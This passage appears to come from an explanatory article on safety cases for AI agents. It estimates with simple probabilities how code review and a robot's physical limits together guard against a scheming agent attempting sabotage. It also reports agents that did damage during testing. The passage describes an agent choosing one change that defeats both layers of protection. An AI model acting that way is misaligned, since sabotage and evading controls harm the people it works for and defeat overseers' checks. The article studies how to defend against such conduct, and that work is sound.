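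Separate layers of protection need less testing, as the designers of nuclear weapons found. Suppose that the agent makes at most one attempt at sabotage in three months, that code review misses one harmful change in 100, and that the robot's physical limits fail to stop one in 100 of those that get through. The chance that an attempt succeeds is:

1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

The scheming limit of one in 40,000 would then hold even if the agent had a 25% chance of attempting sabotage. About 300 tests without a failure would support each layer's figure. But if a tenth of each layer's failures also defeated the other layer, about one attempt in 925 would succeed, and the company would have to show the agent had less than about a 2% chance of attempting sabotage.

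An agent that knew both layers could make this much worse by choosing a change that defeats both. Tests with planted faults measure how often the layers stop faults testers thought of, not the one a skilled agent would choose. Physical limits protect better here because engineers can show a motor's top speed without predicting what the agent will write.

### Who can produce the evidence

RobotCorp cannot examine Gemini's training, and Google cannot know every factory where customers will use the model. Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers supply a safety case with each model, as makers of train and car parts already do. The safety case would state the conditions under which its safety claims hold and what the customer must do to maintain those conditions. A case based on the model's alignment would remain useful even where the customer's oversight was weak, but Barrett and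 colleagues know of no developer that offers one.

Navaie would settle for records that outsiders can inspect, because no finite set of tests can show a general-purpose system is safe in every use. He compares this with medicine, where clinical trials cannot cover every patient but still make claims about a drug easier to challenge. He also rejects aviation's limit of one failure per billion flight hours as a target for AI, because researchers lack the accident data and stable conditions needed to make that number meaningful.

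Taylor, who helped set up the US government's AI testing effort in 2023, regrets not placing evaluators inside the leading companies. He now runs a company that develops AI with trustworthy outputs, so he may gain from stricter checks. But his proposal would address one weakness the break-ins exposed. The agents did their damage while developers were testing them, so a safety case that covered only a model's public release would have come too late.
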